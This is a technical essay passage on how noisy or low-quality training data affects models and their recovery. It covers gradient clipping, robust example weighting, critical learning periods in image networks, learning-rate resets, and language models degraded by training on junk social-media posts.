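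Other details in the paper are missing or inconsistent. It does not give the number of repeats. A single test on 80 flowers can only produce multiples of 1.25%, so the reported 28.55% must be an average or come from a test set of another size. The paper lists 120 samples for Iris and 150 for Wine, but the standard versions have 150 and 178. The Wine experiments used up to 40% wrong labels. As a share of the whole training set, that would be 24 of the 60 examples, too many to fit in one step of 20. The Wine percentages must therefore mean something else, and if the same is true of Iris, the three placements did not contain equal numbers of errors.

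Repeated runs matter in a study this small. In *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data*, Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers on 14,000 records with random label noise and found that the result depended heavily on which labels were wrong. For one classifier, average accuracy over 100 runs was slightly lower with 30% noise than with 40%. Chance could have a much larger effect with only 40 flowers.

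The Iris study is therefore weak evidence that early errors generally matter more. Deep image networks have recovered from early training on scrambled labels. A better test would keep the number of errors fixed, vary only when they appear, repeat each run many times and try several learning-rate schedules.

### Capping the gradient

The harm from a bad batch is easier to limit when it arrives than to repair afterwards. Gradient clipping sets a maximum size for the gradient, τ. If the gradient is larger, training keeps its direction and shortens it:

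clipped gradient = τ × gradient / size of gradient

For the message-size estimate, the gradient is the gap between the estimate and the new figure. If the gradient is capped at 2, the bad figure counts as 2 too high instead of 10, and the estimate moves by 0.2 instead of 1. Seven clean batches then bring the error below 0.1, instead of 22. In the invoice example, the same cap would leave the foreign weight at 0.35 instead of 1, so the error would be smaller but would still last.

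Large training runs routinely clip gradients to keep single steps from growing too large. Clipping is less suited to handling wrong labels. In the spam filter, a word's gradient cannot exceed 1 in size, and Wednesday's wrong labels gave gradients of 0.73 at first. A cap of 0.5 would have reduced those, but it would also have reduced Thursday's correct gradients from 0.76 to 0.5, which would have slowed the repair.

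Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping gives no general protection against wrong labels, even for linear models. Clipping caps the gradient, which amounts to replacing the steep part of the loss curve with a straight line. The loss still grows without limit as the model's score moves further from the given label, so a few extreme examples can still dominate. The paper shows that some data sets can be separated perfectly by a linear classifier, yet training on them with the clipped loss gives a classifier no better than guessing once some labels are flipped at random. This is a worst case, and clipping may still help on ordinary data.

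They also propose a variant that does limit the damage from random label noise. It caps only one factor of the gradient, so an example has less influence when the model gives its label a very low probability. With the cap at 2, the variant multiplies the gradient by 2p whenever the label's probability p is below one half. For a label at 1%, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.02. Wednesday's labels started at 27%, so their gradient would fall only from 0.73 to 0.39.

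A recent experiment shows that the benefit of clipping depends on the training method. In *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) studied a method that saves memory by never computing the gradient directly. It shifts all the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss. They clipped this difference by capping it separately for each example while training RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge how pairs of sentences relate. With 30% of the labels wrong, clipping raised accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7%. Mislabelled examples tended to produce larger differences, so the cap reduced their influence most. With 50% wrong, the benefit disappeared because clean examples hit the cap about as often as mislabelled ones.

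Capping the average over a batch did not produce this gain, because averaging had already mixed the bad examples with the good ones. In ordinary gradient training on data without added noise, capping each example made little difference (88.2% against 87.8%). Models trained with capping were also often far too sure of their answers, because a cap weakens the penalty for being confidently wrong.

### Weighting examples by how plausible they are

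Instead of capping an example's influence, a learner can reduce it further the less plausible the example looks. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, do this for the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. They multiply the influence of each measurement by

weight = 1 / (1 + gap² / c²)

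where the gap is the distance between prediction and measurement, and c sets how large a gap must be to arouse suspicion. They also tried a simpler rule that ignores any measurement whose gap exceeds a limit.

Applying each rule to the message-size estimate, with r = 0.1 and both the cap and c at 2, shows what the protection costs:

| Rule | Shift from a figure 10 too high | Shift from a figure 100 too high | Nights to come within 1 after a real rise of 10 |
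|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| Clipping | 0.2 | 0.2 | 47 |
| Weighting | 0.04 | 0.004 | almost 150 |
| Ignoring gaps above 2 | 0 | 0 | never |

The more completely a rule blocks errors, the longer it delays real changes, and the strictest rule blocks them forever. None of these rules can avoid this tradeoff, because a real rise and a logging fault produce the same gap on the first night.

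Duran-Martin and colleagues tested their filters on small neural networks that learned from table rows one at a time. After a clean warm-up on a tenth of the rows, they replaced one target in ten with a random number. Both the weighting version and the ignoring version had lower typical error than online gradient descent and took less time per step. The other robust filters were much slower. In a separate simulation of the atmosphere, the weighted filters were also less sensitive to the choice of limit than a filter that clips. The researchers kept the correct targets stable in the network test, so it does not measure the delay in the last column of the table.

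Karakulev, Zachariah and Singh (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables*, estimate the chance that each example is sound. They imagine a hidden coin toss behind every example, which determines whether it comes from the true source or a corrupting one. Nobody sees the toss, but the model's loss on the example gives a clue to the result. For a classifier, their formula comes to

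chance of being sound = m × p / (m × p + 1 − m)

where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label and m is the average chance over the batch. The update then uses these chances as weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × sum of (chance of being sound × gradient)

The method recomputes m for every batch by applying the formula repeatedly, so it needs no advance estimate of how much data is bad. Because p cannot exceed 1, no new chance can exceed the old average, and repeating the formula endlessly would drive every chance to zero. A classifier therefore needs a safeguard, such as stopping early or rescaling.

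If m is 0.9, a label that the model gives a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.08, so it has almost no effect. The filter gave Wednesday's wrong labels a probability of 27%, so they would get a weight of 0.71. As the filter learned them over the fifty steps, their weight would rise to 0.87. On Thursday the correct labels would start with a weight of only 0.68. This weighting protects a model that is already confident and correct, but it would have done little to protect this filter.

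Karakulev and colleagues tested the weighted learner on a stream of 24,075 smartphone sensor readings, which it had to classify as rest or activity. Each step supplied 100 readings for training and another 100 for testing. In every training batch, they flipped between 0 and 30% of the "activity" labels, most often around 10%. The weighted learner detected activity more reliably throughout than ordinary gradient descent did. It also beat an earlier robust method that had to be given the 30% maximum in advance. The researchers deliberately left out concept drift, so the result shows that the learner resists changing amounts of noise, but not that it can handle noise combined with real changes in the data.

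Another problem is that a network large enough to memorize its training set eventually gives every label, including the wrong ones, a probability near 1. The formula then assigns all examples the same weight. To address this, Karakulev and colleagues set the lowest weights to zero once accuracy on a held-out set begins to fall. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, with 45% of the labels switched to one particular wrong class, this gave 89.1% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for standard training. The network made many passes over a stored data set, which a learner that sees each batch only once cannot do.

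### Filtering each batch with a second model

RAD, a system that Zhao and colleagues built for noisy streams, gives each example a weight of one or zero. It uses a label model and a classifier, both first trained on a batch of data known to be clean. When a new batch arrives, the label model predicts each example's label. RAD keeps the examples whose given label matches the prediction, discards the rest, and retrains both models on everything kept so far. For the final prediction, it uses the more confident model when the two disagree. Retraining on all the kept data for every batch gives up much of the computation that incremental learning would save.

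Zhao and colleagues tested RAD on attacks against internet-connected devices and on failures of computing tasks in a Google cluster. With 40% of the labels wrong, RAD reached 98.95% accuracy on the attacks and 85.03% on the task failures, while the classifier alone, without filtering, reached 92.27% and 71.02%. But RAD also benefits from combining two models. Without filtering, the same pair of models scored 97.51% and 74.92%, and the label model alone scored 83.35% on the task failures. Compared with the best unfiltered alternative, the filter added 1.4 percentage points on the attacks and 1.7 on the task failures.

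RAD also needs enough clean data at the start. It began with 6,000 clean examples in these tests, and its accuracy fell when Zhao and colleagues gave it fewer. They warn that the classifier may repeat the label model's mistakes, since it learns only from examples the label model selects. For the same reason, RAD could reject a real change as noise. If a gang began sending fake invoices, a label model trained on earlier mail would probably predict "legitimate", and RAD would discard users' correct reports.

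Another version of RAD settles such cases by getting the true label from an expert when both models' predictions differ from the given label. This raised accuracy on the task failures to 90.77%, close to the 91.08% that the two models reached with entirely clean labels. With 30% noise and the expert limited to checking a fifth of each batch, accuracy was 90.00%, compared with 87.83% when the same number of examples were chosen at random. The models' predictions therefore helped identify which labels the expert should check.

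*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026) suggests that a filter should not be too strict. Its method draws a few examples at each step, sets aside those with the highest loss, and updates the model on one of the others at random. Always choosing the example with the lowest loss avoids most bad data, but training often stalls because the model already handles such examples well. An intermediate cut-off often beat both this rule and ordinary training, and the best results often came when the share of examples kept was close to the share that was clean. The company would have to estimate that share, and on Wednesday it would not have known that anything had changed.

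*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) tests a gentler approach, which visits suspect examples less often but gives them more weight at each visit. A highly suspect example might come up an eleventh as often with eleven times the weight, so its average pull on the model is unchanged. Even so, accuracy rose by at least 2.5 points over ordinary training with 10% wrong labels and by at least 9.3 points with 25%. By the end, ordinary training had memorized 56 to 97% of the wrong labels, compared with 8 to 17% under the new schedule. Clean examples have time to undo a bad example's effect before its next visit, through the same fading that repaired the message-size estimate. Much of the gain came from avoiding late memorization, and it shrank to between 1.6 and 2.9 points when the comparison allowed training to stop at the best moment.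 On clean data, the method lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

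## Image networks trained first on blurred pictures

The Iris experiment gave only weak evidence that early errors do more harm than late ones. Experiments on deep image networks give better evidence. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on correctly labelled photographs that were blurred at first and sharp later. They concluded that after a long enough blurred start, no amount of further training would bring a network up to normal performance.

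Achille and colleagues took the idea of a critical period from biology. A kitten that has one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye, while covering it later does little. They use the term for a stretch of training when bad data does lasting harm that it would not do at another time.

### The blur experiment

Achille and colleagues shrank 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which destroys the fine detail. They trained each network on these blurred images for a varying number of epochs (passes over all the training images), then on the originals for 160 epochs. Every network therefore trained on the same number of sharp images, regardless of how long it had trained on blurred ones.

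The network recovered if the blur ended early enough, but if it lasted beyond 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was clearly higher than without blur, up to three times as high. In a second test, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began late. The message-size estimate shows the opposite pattern.

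Achille and colleagues also found the effect in a ResNet, in a network trained with the Adam rule, and in a network without convolutional layers that learned to read handwritten digits. The effect was larger in networks with more layers.

### Which corruptions leave a mark

A network first trained with all its images upside down, or with permuted labels, soon reached its normal accuracy once the images or labels were corrected. A network still has to learn edges and textures from upside-down images, and one trained on permuted labels mostly has to change its last layer afterwards.

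Replacing every image with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring the images. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that photographs have no fine structure, while one trained on noise learns nothing about photographs. Networks also learn something useful from blurred pictures. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020), 40 epochs of training on them prepared a network about as well as 500 ordinary training steps when the goal was to find small sub-networks that train well.

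Stanisław Pawlak repeated the blur experiment with an 18-layer ResNet in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* and found the same pattern, with accuracies about one percentage point lower. Pawlak then compared 17 standard corruptions at severity 5, the top of the usual scale. The table shows how much each one lowered final accuracy when the learning rate fell steadily throughout training.

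| Loss of final accuracy | Corruption in the first phase |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, colour saturation, spatter |
| Under 2 points | Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur; fog, frost, snow; impulse noise |
| Over 2 points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, glass blur, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, speckle noise |

Changes to colour and brightness did no harm, while most of the worst corruptions disturb small-scale structure. How the corruptions rank also depends on severity. Gaussian noise did more harm than pixelation or Gaussian blur at severity 5 after 140 bad epochs, but less than either at severity 9. This fits the earlier result with pure noise. The most harmful pictures seem to be those that still contain enough information to learn from, but in a misleading form.

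Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, argue that early blur can also help. They reduced the blur in stages over the first 40 of 200 epochs and kept about a fifth of the images blurred after that. For a ResNet, the error rose from 5.2% to 6.9% on sharp images but fell from 25.0% to 18.8% on images with other corruptions, such as snow or noise. Most of this benefit seems to come from including blurred images in training, not from showing them first. In a separate comparison, blurring a fifth of the images throughout training gave errors of 6.2% on sharp images and 18.0% on corrupted ones, against 6.6% and 17.6% for the staged method.

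In one of Raj and Gandhi's control runs, the network trained on strongly blurred images for 20 epochs and then on only sharp images for 180. It did much worse, ending with a 20.2% error on sharp images. Raj and Gandhi attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, but forgetting how to classify blurred images should not in itself make a network worse at sharp ones. The result is also hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which the severe harm began only after 40 to 60 epochs.

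### Fisher information and lost plasticity

To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. Fisher information expresses this as a number. Their version, summed over all the weights, is

Fisher information = average of (size of the gradient of log p(y | x))²

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x. The average runs over the training images, with the labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions instead of from the true labels.

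In the spam filter, for example, the gradient for a word's weight is p minus the label, where p is the predicted probability of spam. The Fisher information for that weight is the average of the squared gradient over labels drawn from p, which equals p × (1 − p). This is 0.20 at a spam probability of 27% and 0.01 at 1%, so a small change in the weight alters the prediction more when the spam probability is closer to 50%. When the Fisher information for a weight is close to zero, changing the weight slightly, or sometimes removing it, has little effect.

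In an image network trained normally, Fisher information rose steeply during the first epochs and then fell, while accuracy continued to improve slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorization and the fall as the network discarding unnecessary connections. Sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve and peaked at about the same time.

They also measured how much information each layer held. The middle layers held most of it when the network trained without blur, but the top layers did when it trained with blur, which leaves only coarse shapes. If the blur ended early, information moved back to the middle layers, but if it ended late, the distribution hardly changed, which they call a loss of information plasticity. After a late end to the blur, the first layer's filters (the small patterns it detects) also stayed smooth, while a normal network has many that respond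 to fine detail. The gradients reaching the first layers were at least as large as usual, so a lack of correction was not the cause.

Fisher information also approximates curvature, or how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. On this interpretation, the network passes through narrow, steep regions of the loss early in training and then enters a wide valley, which it can no longer leave if the data changes afterward.

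The measurements fit this account but do not establish it. Matching the two curves required a formula with three adjustable constants. Part of the later fall in Fisher information may also come from growing confidence, since p × (1 − p) shrinks as predictions approach certainty, whether or not the network can still change. Changing Fisher information directly gives stronger evidence than comparing curves. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) penalized it during training, which significantly improved final accuracy on new data. They also found that very high Fisher information early in training was associated with poor final results. The early peak therefore seems to matter, but their result doesn't show that it prevents a network first trained on blurred images from recovering.

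### The same effect without nonlinear steps

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the simplest network that has a critical period. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one table of weights after another, with no nonlinear step between them. A single table could compute the same result, but the deep version learns differently. When the data covers every case, the strength a of each pattern in the network approaches its correct value s at the rate

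growth of a = D × a^(2 − 2/D) × (s − a)

where D is the number of layers. With one layer, the rate depends only on the gap s − a, as in the message-size estimate. With more layers, it also depends on how strong the pattern already is. For the same gap, a pattern with strength 0.01 grows 100 times more slowly than one with strength 1 in a two-layer network, and 464 times more slowly in a three-layer network. A head start therefore matters more as depth increases.

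Kleinman and colleagues first used this to study competition. They built a network with two parallel pathways whose outputs add up, and stopped one from learning for a while. When they did this early in training, the other pathway grew until it supplied the whole pattern, which left no error to correct the blocked pathway once it could learn again. A late interruption changed nothing because both pathways already supplied part of the pattern. The network's output was correct in both cases, so the early interruption permanently changed only its internal arrangement.

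Their other experiment produced lasting errors. The network had to fill in a 100-by-100 table after seeing 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. The complete table was a combination of five patterns. A deep linear network that starts from small random weights tends to find a solution with few patterns, which suits this task. But if the network had first trained long enough on a different table made of ten patterns, it kept too many of them. The extra patterns fit the 2,000 visible entries but made its predictions for the hidden ones wrong. Another 30,000 epochs at a constant learning rate did not remove them.

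The harm disappeared with 3,000 or 4,000 visible entries. More varied data can remove such harm even when more passes over the same data do not, as with the foreign-currency weight in the invoice example. A first table with only two patterns did no harm, and neither did any first table when the network had one layer. But a one-layer network never learns anything about entries it has not seen, so there was little for a first table to harm.

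### Resetting the learning rate

In the main blur experiments, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, including during the blurred phase. Pawlak used the same schedule, starting at 0.1. After 100 blurred epochs, the rate is down to 0.0048, about a twentieth of its original value, when training on sharp images begins. The learning rates over the 160 clean epochs add up to 3.3 for a network with no blurred phase and 0.16 for this one, so this network has far less opportunity to change, even though both train on the same number of sharp images.

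Training for longer would hardly help, because the rate keeps shrinking and any number of epochs after the 160th would together add less than 1% to that sum. The claim that further training could not repair the harm was therefore almost certain to hold under this schedule.

Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 when the sharp images arrived, which greatly reduced the gap after blur, leaving only a small one. Without a reset, a warm start on only 1,000 of the 50,000 images did more harm than the blur, but the same reset removed that gap completely. Higher restart values worked better. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 bad epochs made things worse, because the ordinary schedule would still have been at 0.054 or 0.030.

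Larger steps could free a network by driving its weights out of narrow valleys in the loss and letting them settle in wide ones. Suppose the gradient in a narrow valley is 50 times a weight's distance from the bottom. At a learning rate of 0.0048, each step multiplies that distance by 0.76, and the weight settles. At 0.1, each step multiplies it by −4, so the weight jumps from side to side and out of the valley. In a wider valley, where the gradient is only 5 times the distance, a rate of 0.1 halves the distance at each step, so the weight settles.

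Weight decay probably helps too, because its strength is proportional to the learning rate. With Pawlak's settings and plain gradient descent, weight decay would shrink weights that nothing else keeps from shrinking by about 48% over the 160 epochs after a learning-rate reset. Without a reset, it would shrink them by only 3% after 100 epochs of blur. The reset therefore gradually does some of what shrink and perturb does at once.

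Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, had already found that a learning rate ten times higher in the second phase closed much but not all of the warm-start gap. They suggest that a network trained earlier has learned to ignore irrelevant image features, such as background patterns. Its updates are then less noisy and explore fewer solutions, and a higher learning rate compensates by amplifying the remaining noise.

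The reset saves no computing in these experiments, because a clean phase of 160 epochs that starts at 0.1 is the same training a new network would get. A reset would be more useful if it needed fewer epochs than a fresh start, but Pawlak does not report a shorter clean phase.

### The effect at a constant learning rate

The falling learning rate does not seem to be the whole cause of the harm. Achille and colleagues still found a critical period when the rate stayed constant, although it took longer to develop. Berariu and colleagues also found the warm-start gap at constant rates with four training rules. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) reports that blurring one half of each image had similar effects whether the rate was fixed or falling.

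These results show that the harm can occur without a falling learning rate. A high rate might still repair it, since the constant rates in the blur experiments were low. Achille and colleagues used 0.001 on CIFAR-10, which their falling schedule would reach only after about 128 epochs, and the half-image experiment used 0.0005. The constant-rate experiments are compatible with Pawlak's reset because small steps, whether constant or shrinking, leave the network close to what it learned from blurred pictures, while large steps move it away.

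Low learning rates alone cannot explain the harm either. At the same constant rate, networks that saw sharp images from the beginning ended up more accurate than those that began with blurred ones. The weights left by the blurred phase are harder to improve than random weights, and the success of the reset does not explain why.

A constant setting also does not guarantee steps of constant effect. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer, so that doubling the weights before it leaves the output unchanged. What counts is then the size of a step relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, define the effective learning rate for gradient descent as

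effective learning rate = learning rate / (size of the weights)²

If the weights double in size, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter. *Norm matters* (2018) explains that this happens in networks with batch normalization when no weight decay keeps the weights small. Achille and colleagues' digit-recognition network had a fixed learning rate, batch normalization and no weight decay, so its effective learning rate may well have fallen during the blurred phase. They did use weight decay on CIFAR-10, but at a rate of 0.001 it would shrink the weights by only about 6% in 160 epochs.

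Lyle and colleagues kept the weights at their initial size and raised the learning rate again for the second phase of a warm start. The network then reached the same accuracy whether it had first trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Raising the rate while letting the weights grow worked less well and changed the network's features less, so an engineer whose reset fails should check how large the weights have become. In some of the Atari games they tested, repeated increases in the learning rate made training unstable, and limiting the increases to an early period gave better results.

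For blur, a more decisive test would keep the effective learning rate high and constant through both phases. If the harm still appeared, small weight updates could not be its main cause.

### Harm that overall accuracy hides

In another of Pawlak's experiments, only some classes had blurred images in the first phase. When one class was affected, the network afterwards often mistook images of other classes for it. When five of the ten were affected, the network confused the two groups in both directions, but did not confuse the five clean classes with one another. This is probably because blur alone had been enough to tell the groups apart, so the network learned less about what distinguishes the objects themselves.

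Overall accuracy can remain high throughout. If a test set has ten equally large classes and accuracy on one of them falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 2. A company that tracks only overall accuracy could mistake this for ordinary variation, but a table of which classes the model confuses would show the problem. Pawlak concludes that a learning-rate reset helps less with this kind of harm, but does not compare the affected classes with and without a reset.

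In the half-image experiment, Kleinman and colleagues fed the left and right halves of each image through separate pathways that joined later, and at first blurred only the right half. After 180 more epochs with both halves sharp, they measured how strongly each unit near the output responded to either side. In a normal network the units responded about equally to both, but after a long blurred phase they responded almost entirely to the left. Accuracy fell much less than the response to the right half, because the left half is usually enough to recognise the object. The reliance on the left half would become a serious problem only if that half were later missing or damaged.

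When a task needs both inputs, the loss also lowers accuracy. Kleinman and colleagues trained a network to recognise actions from two frames of a video, and for part of the training they paired frames from unrelated videos. When they did this early, final accuracy fell by up to 20%. A network that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the frames, often using the other frame, was much less affected. This suggests choosing a training task that rewards combining the inputs, at least when bad early data is likely.

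### What "permanent" means here

The damage from early blur is persistent in the sense that 160 epochs of training on sharp images did not remove it under the original schedule. It was never irrecoverable, because anyone with the sharp images could train a new network from random weights. Pawlak found that training the damaged network on the same images with a higher learning rate also removes most of the damage. Whether longer training or an even higher rate would remove the small remainder is an open question.

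A network that has passed its critical period may be able to recover in other ways. *A critical period for developing face recognition* reports partial recovery in face-recognition networks through knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. This requires an undamaged network to imitate, and a company that has one could usually use it instead.

Like shrink and perturb, a reset can erase learning that only the old data could restore. Pawlak's clean phase contained all 50,000 images, but a company that has kept only its newest data should first try the reset on a copy of the model and check the copy's accuracy on older kinds of input.

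## Language models trained further on junk text

In the blur experiments, the bad data came first. But when a company updates a language model with new web text, the model has already learned from trillions of tokens, which might protect it from a bad batch. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* by taking four models that had already learned to follow instructions and training them a little further on posts from Twitter, now X. The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. (The number before the B gives the parameters in billions.)

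### Two definitions of junk

The first definition counts a post as junk if it has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Posts in the matching control set have more than 100 tokens and at most 500 such reactions. The second definition is based on content. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into high-quality ones and junk, such as conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about exotic holidays. Its labels matched human judgements for 76% of a sample. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens, the total in all the long posts that Xing and colleagues had. Llama 3's original training used 15 trillion tokens, about 12 million times as many.

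Each model went through its set three times in continued pretraining. It then trained on 5,000 instructions with answers from Alpaca, a public collection, because further training on raw text makes a model worse at following instructions. The original models trained on the same 5,000 examples to make the comparison fair.

The table gives Llama's results under the first definition. Reasoning is the percentage of correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when the model writes out its reasoning first. RULER tests how well a model finds and combines information in a long text, and one of its tasks is extracting the most common words. Risk measures how far the model complies with harmful requests from the AdvBench set, so lower is better.

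| Share of junk | Reasoning | Word extraction | All RULER tasks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 91.8 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

More junk generally did more harm, but unevenly. Replacing the first fifth of the control posts with junk cost less than one point of reasoning, while replacing the last fifth cost almost seven. (The paper's abstract gives 74.9% for reasoning and 84.4% for word extraction at 0% junk, but its full list of results has the figures shown here.)

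Junk by the second definition was less harmful. Llama scored 67.7% on reasoning after training only on this junk, against 76.6% for the control, and 77.6% when one fifth of the training posts were high-quality. The other models lost less than Llama. After training on junk by the first definition, Llama scored 14.9 points below its control on reasoning, compared with 6.7 points for the smallest Qwen model, 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B. Size does not explain Llama's sensitivity, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter one lost 6.

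Much of Llama's loss came from leaving out the reasoning. After training on junk text, it got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and in about three quarters of those cases it gave an answer with no reasoning. (A second count in the paper gives 84%.) The shortness of the posts does not seem to explain most of this, since a model trained on posts chosen only for shortness skipped its reasoning in 30% of its errors. Posts chosen only for popularity lowered reasoning scores by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for posts chosen only for shortness, each measured against its own control. Popularity isn't a property of the text itself, so something in popular posts must cause the effect. Xing and colleagues found more anger and negative sentiment in the short, popular posts, but they did not test whether these cause the harm.

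### How much harm ordinary text does

Llama also got worse when Xing and colleagues trained it on text that wasn't junk. They used equal amounts of randomly chosen posts and of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and kept the training settings the same.

| Text used for further training | Reasoning | All RULER tasks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts, less popular | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
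| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The C4 pages lowered reasoning scores by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop caused by the junk. On long texts, however, the junk did far more harm than the web pages, so that loss seems specific to the posts. The safety results are harder to attribute to junk. Under the second definition, the risk score rose to nearly the same level after junk (84.4) as after high-quality posts (83.8). Xing and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety training.

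The results on personality questionnaires also depend heavily on whether the junk-trained model is compared with the original model or with one trained on control posts. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. In Qwen3 4B, the same score fell from 21.5 to 2.1.

The learning rate mattered at least as much as the choice of text. Llama scored 71.0 on RULER after training on the junk at the usual rate of 0.00001. At ten times that rate, it scored 11.6 after the junk and 40.3 after the control posts, so the control posts at the high rate did more damage than the junk at the usual rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, it scored 87.6 after the junk, but it also learned less from the new text, which is the same tradeoff as in the message-size estimate.

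### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model that had trained only on short, popular posts. They first had it revise its answers after reading a list of their faults, without changing its weights. When the damaged model wrote the list itself, it skipped fewer steps but made more errors overall. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the list, the damaged model skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model after six rounds, and many more of its answers were correct. The damaged model could therefore still write out its reasoning, but GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes, so its feedback partly explains the correct answers.

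The other repairs changed the weights. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In separate runs, they trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or up to 1.2 million tokens of control posts, then instruction-tuned it. The instruction examples helped more than either kind of plain text. The best results still fell short of the original model by 17.3 points on reasoning, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on risk.

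Based on the scores in the tables above, the gaps before the repairs were 20.0, 22.9 and 27.4 points. The repairs thus removed more than half of the loss on long texts and about a third of the loss in safety, but only 2.7 points of the loss in reasoning.

That comparison is valid only if both sets of gaps use the same baseline, and the paper has two baselines. In the main results, the original Llama scores 47.5% on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning and 93.9 on RULER. In a separate test of what instruction tuning contributes, it scores 53.2% and 91.3, perhaps because that version had not received the extra 5,000 examples. The chart of the repairs shows the baseline only as a line. If that line represents the second version, and if that version also scores 5.7 points higher with written reasoning, the initial gap was 25.7 points and the repairs removed 8.4 of them. Most of the reasoning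 loss remained with either baseline.

Xing and colleagues conclude that the harm is deeply internalized, which goes further than these tests can show. Training on C4 lowered even an undamaged Llama to 66.6% on reasoning, so a repair with C4 might have left a gap of about ten points even if it had removed every effect of the junk. They do not report what 50,000 instruction examples do to an undamaged model, so part of the gap that remained after instruction training could also come from the training itself. They tested the repairs on only one model, the most sensitive of the four, and used very little clean text. The smallest effective web updates by Öncel and colleagues used 6 billion tokens, 2,500 times the largest amount of C4 used here.

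The damage is persistent but not irrecoverable, because anyone with the original Llama weights could simply load that earlier checkpoint.

### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

A low score after an update can mean that the model has lost an ability or only that it has stopped using it. After training on junk text and before any instruction tuning, Llama scored 29.6 on RULER. The first 5,000 instruction examples raised this to 71.8. The model is unlikely to have learned to search long texts from 5,000 general examples, so most of that ability had probably survived. On ARC-Challenge without written reasoning, the same examples helped the control model more than the damaged one, widening the gap between them from 5.2 to 7.1 points.

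*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer case of hidden knowledge. A model's accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on another. Retraining on half of the first task's data then showed that the model still had the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how this can happen in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small language model on invented biographies, then only on new ones. When the new answers resembled those of only one group of old facts, recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly and permanently declined.

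Their explanation starts from the fact that questions about different people have a common structure. An update for one new fact therefore also moves the model's internal signal for every old fact. If all the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary, these movements point the same way and add up. In their simplified model, the movement of every old signal is approximately

speed of common shift = share of structure in common × average error on the new facts

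Suppose that for an old fact the correct answer scores 8, a similar wrong answer scores 5, and the best answer from the new region scores 4. A common shift then adds 6 to the score of every answer in the new region. The best new answer now scores 10, which is higher than the correct answer, although the correct answer still scores higher than the similar wrong one. Removing the shift gives the correct answer the highest score again.

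Language models rescale their internal signals to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the part of the signal that identifies each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and continued training alone can then reverse it. However, changes specific to single facts keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting decline. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update.

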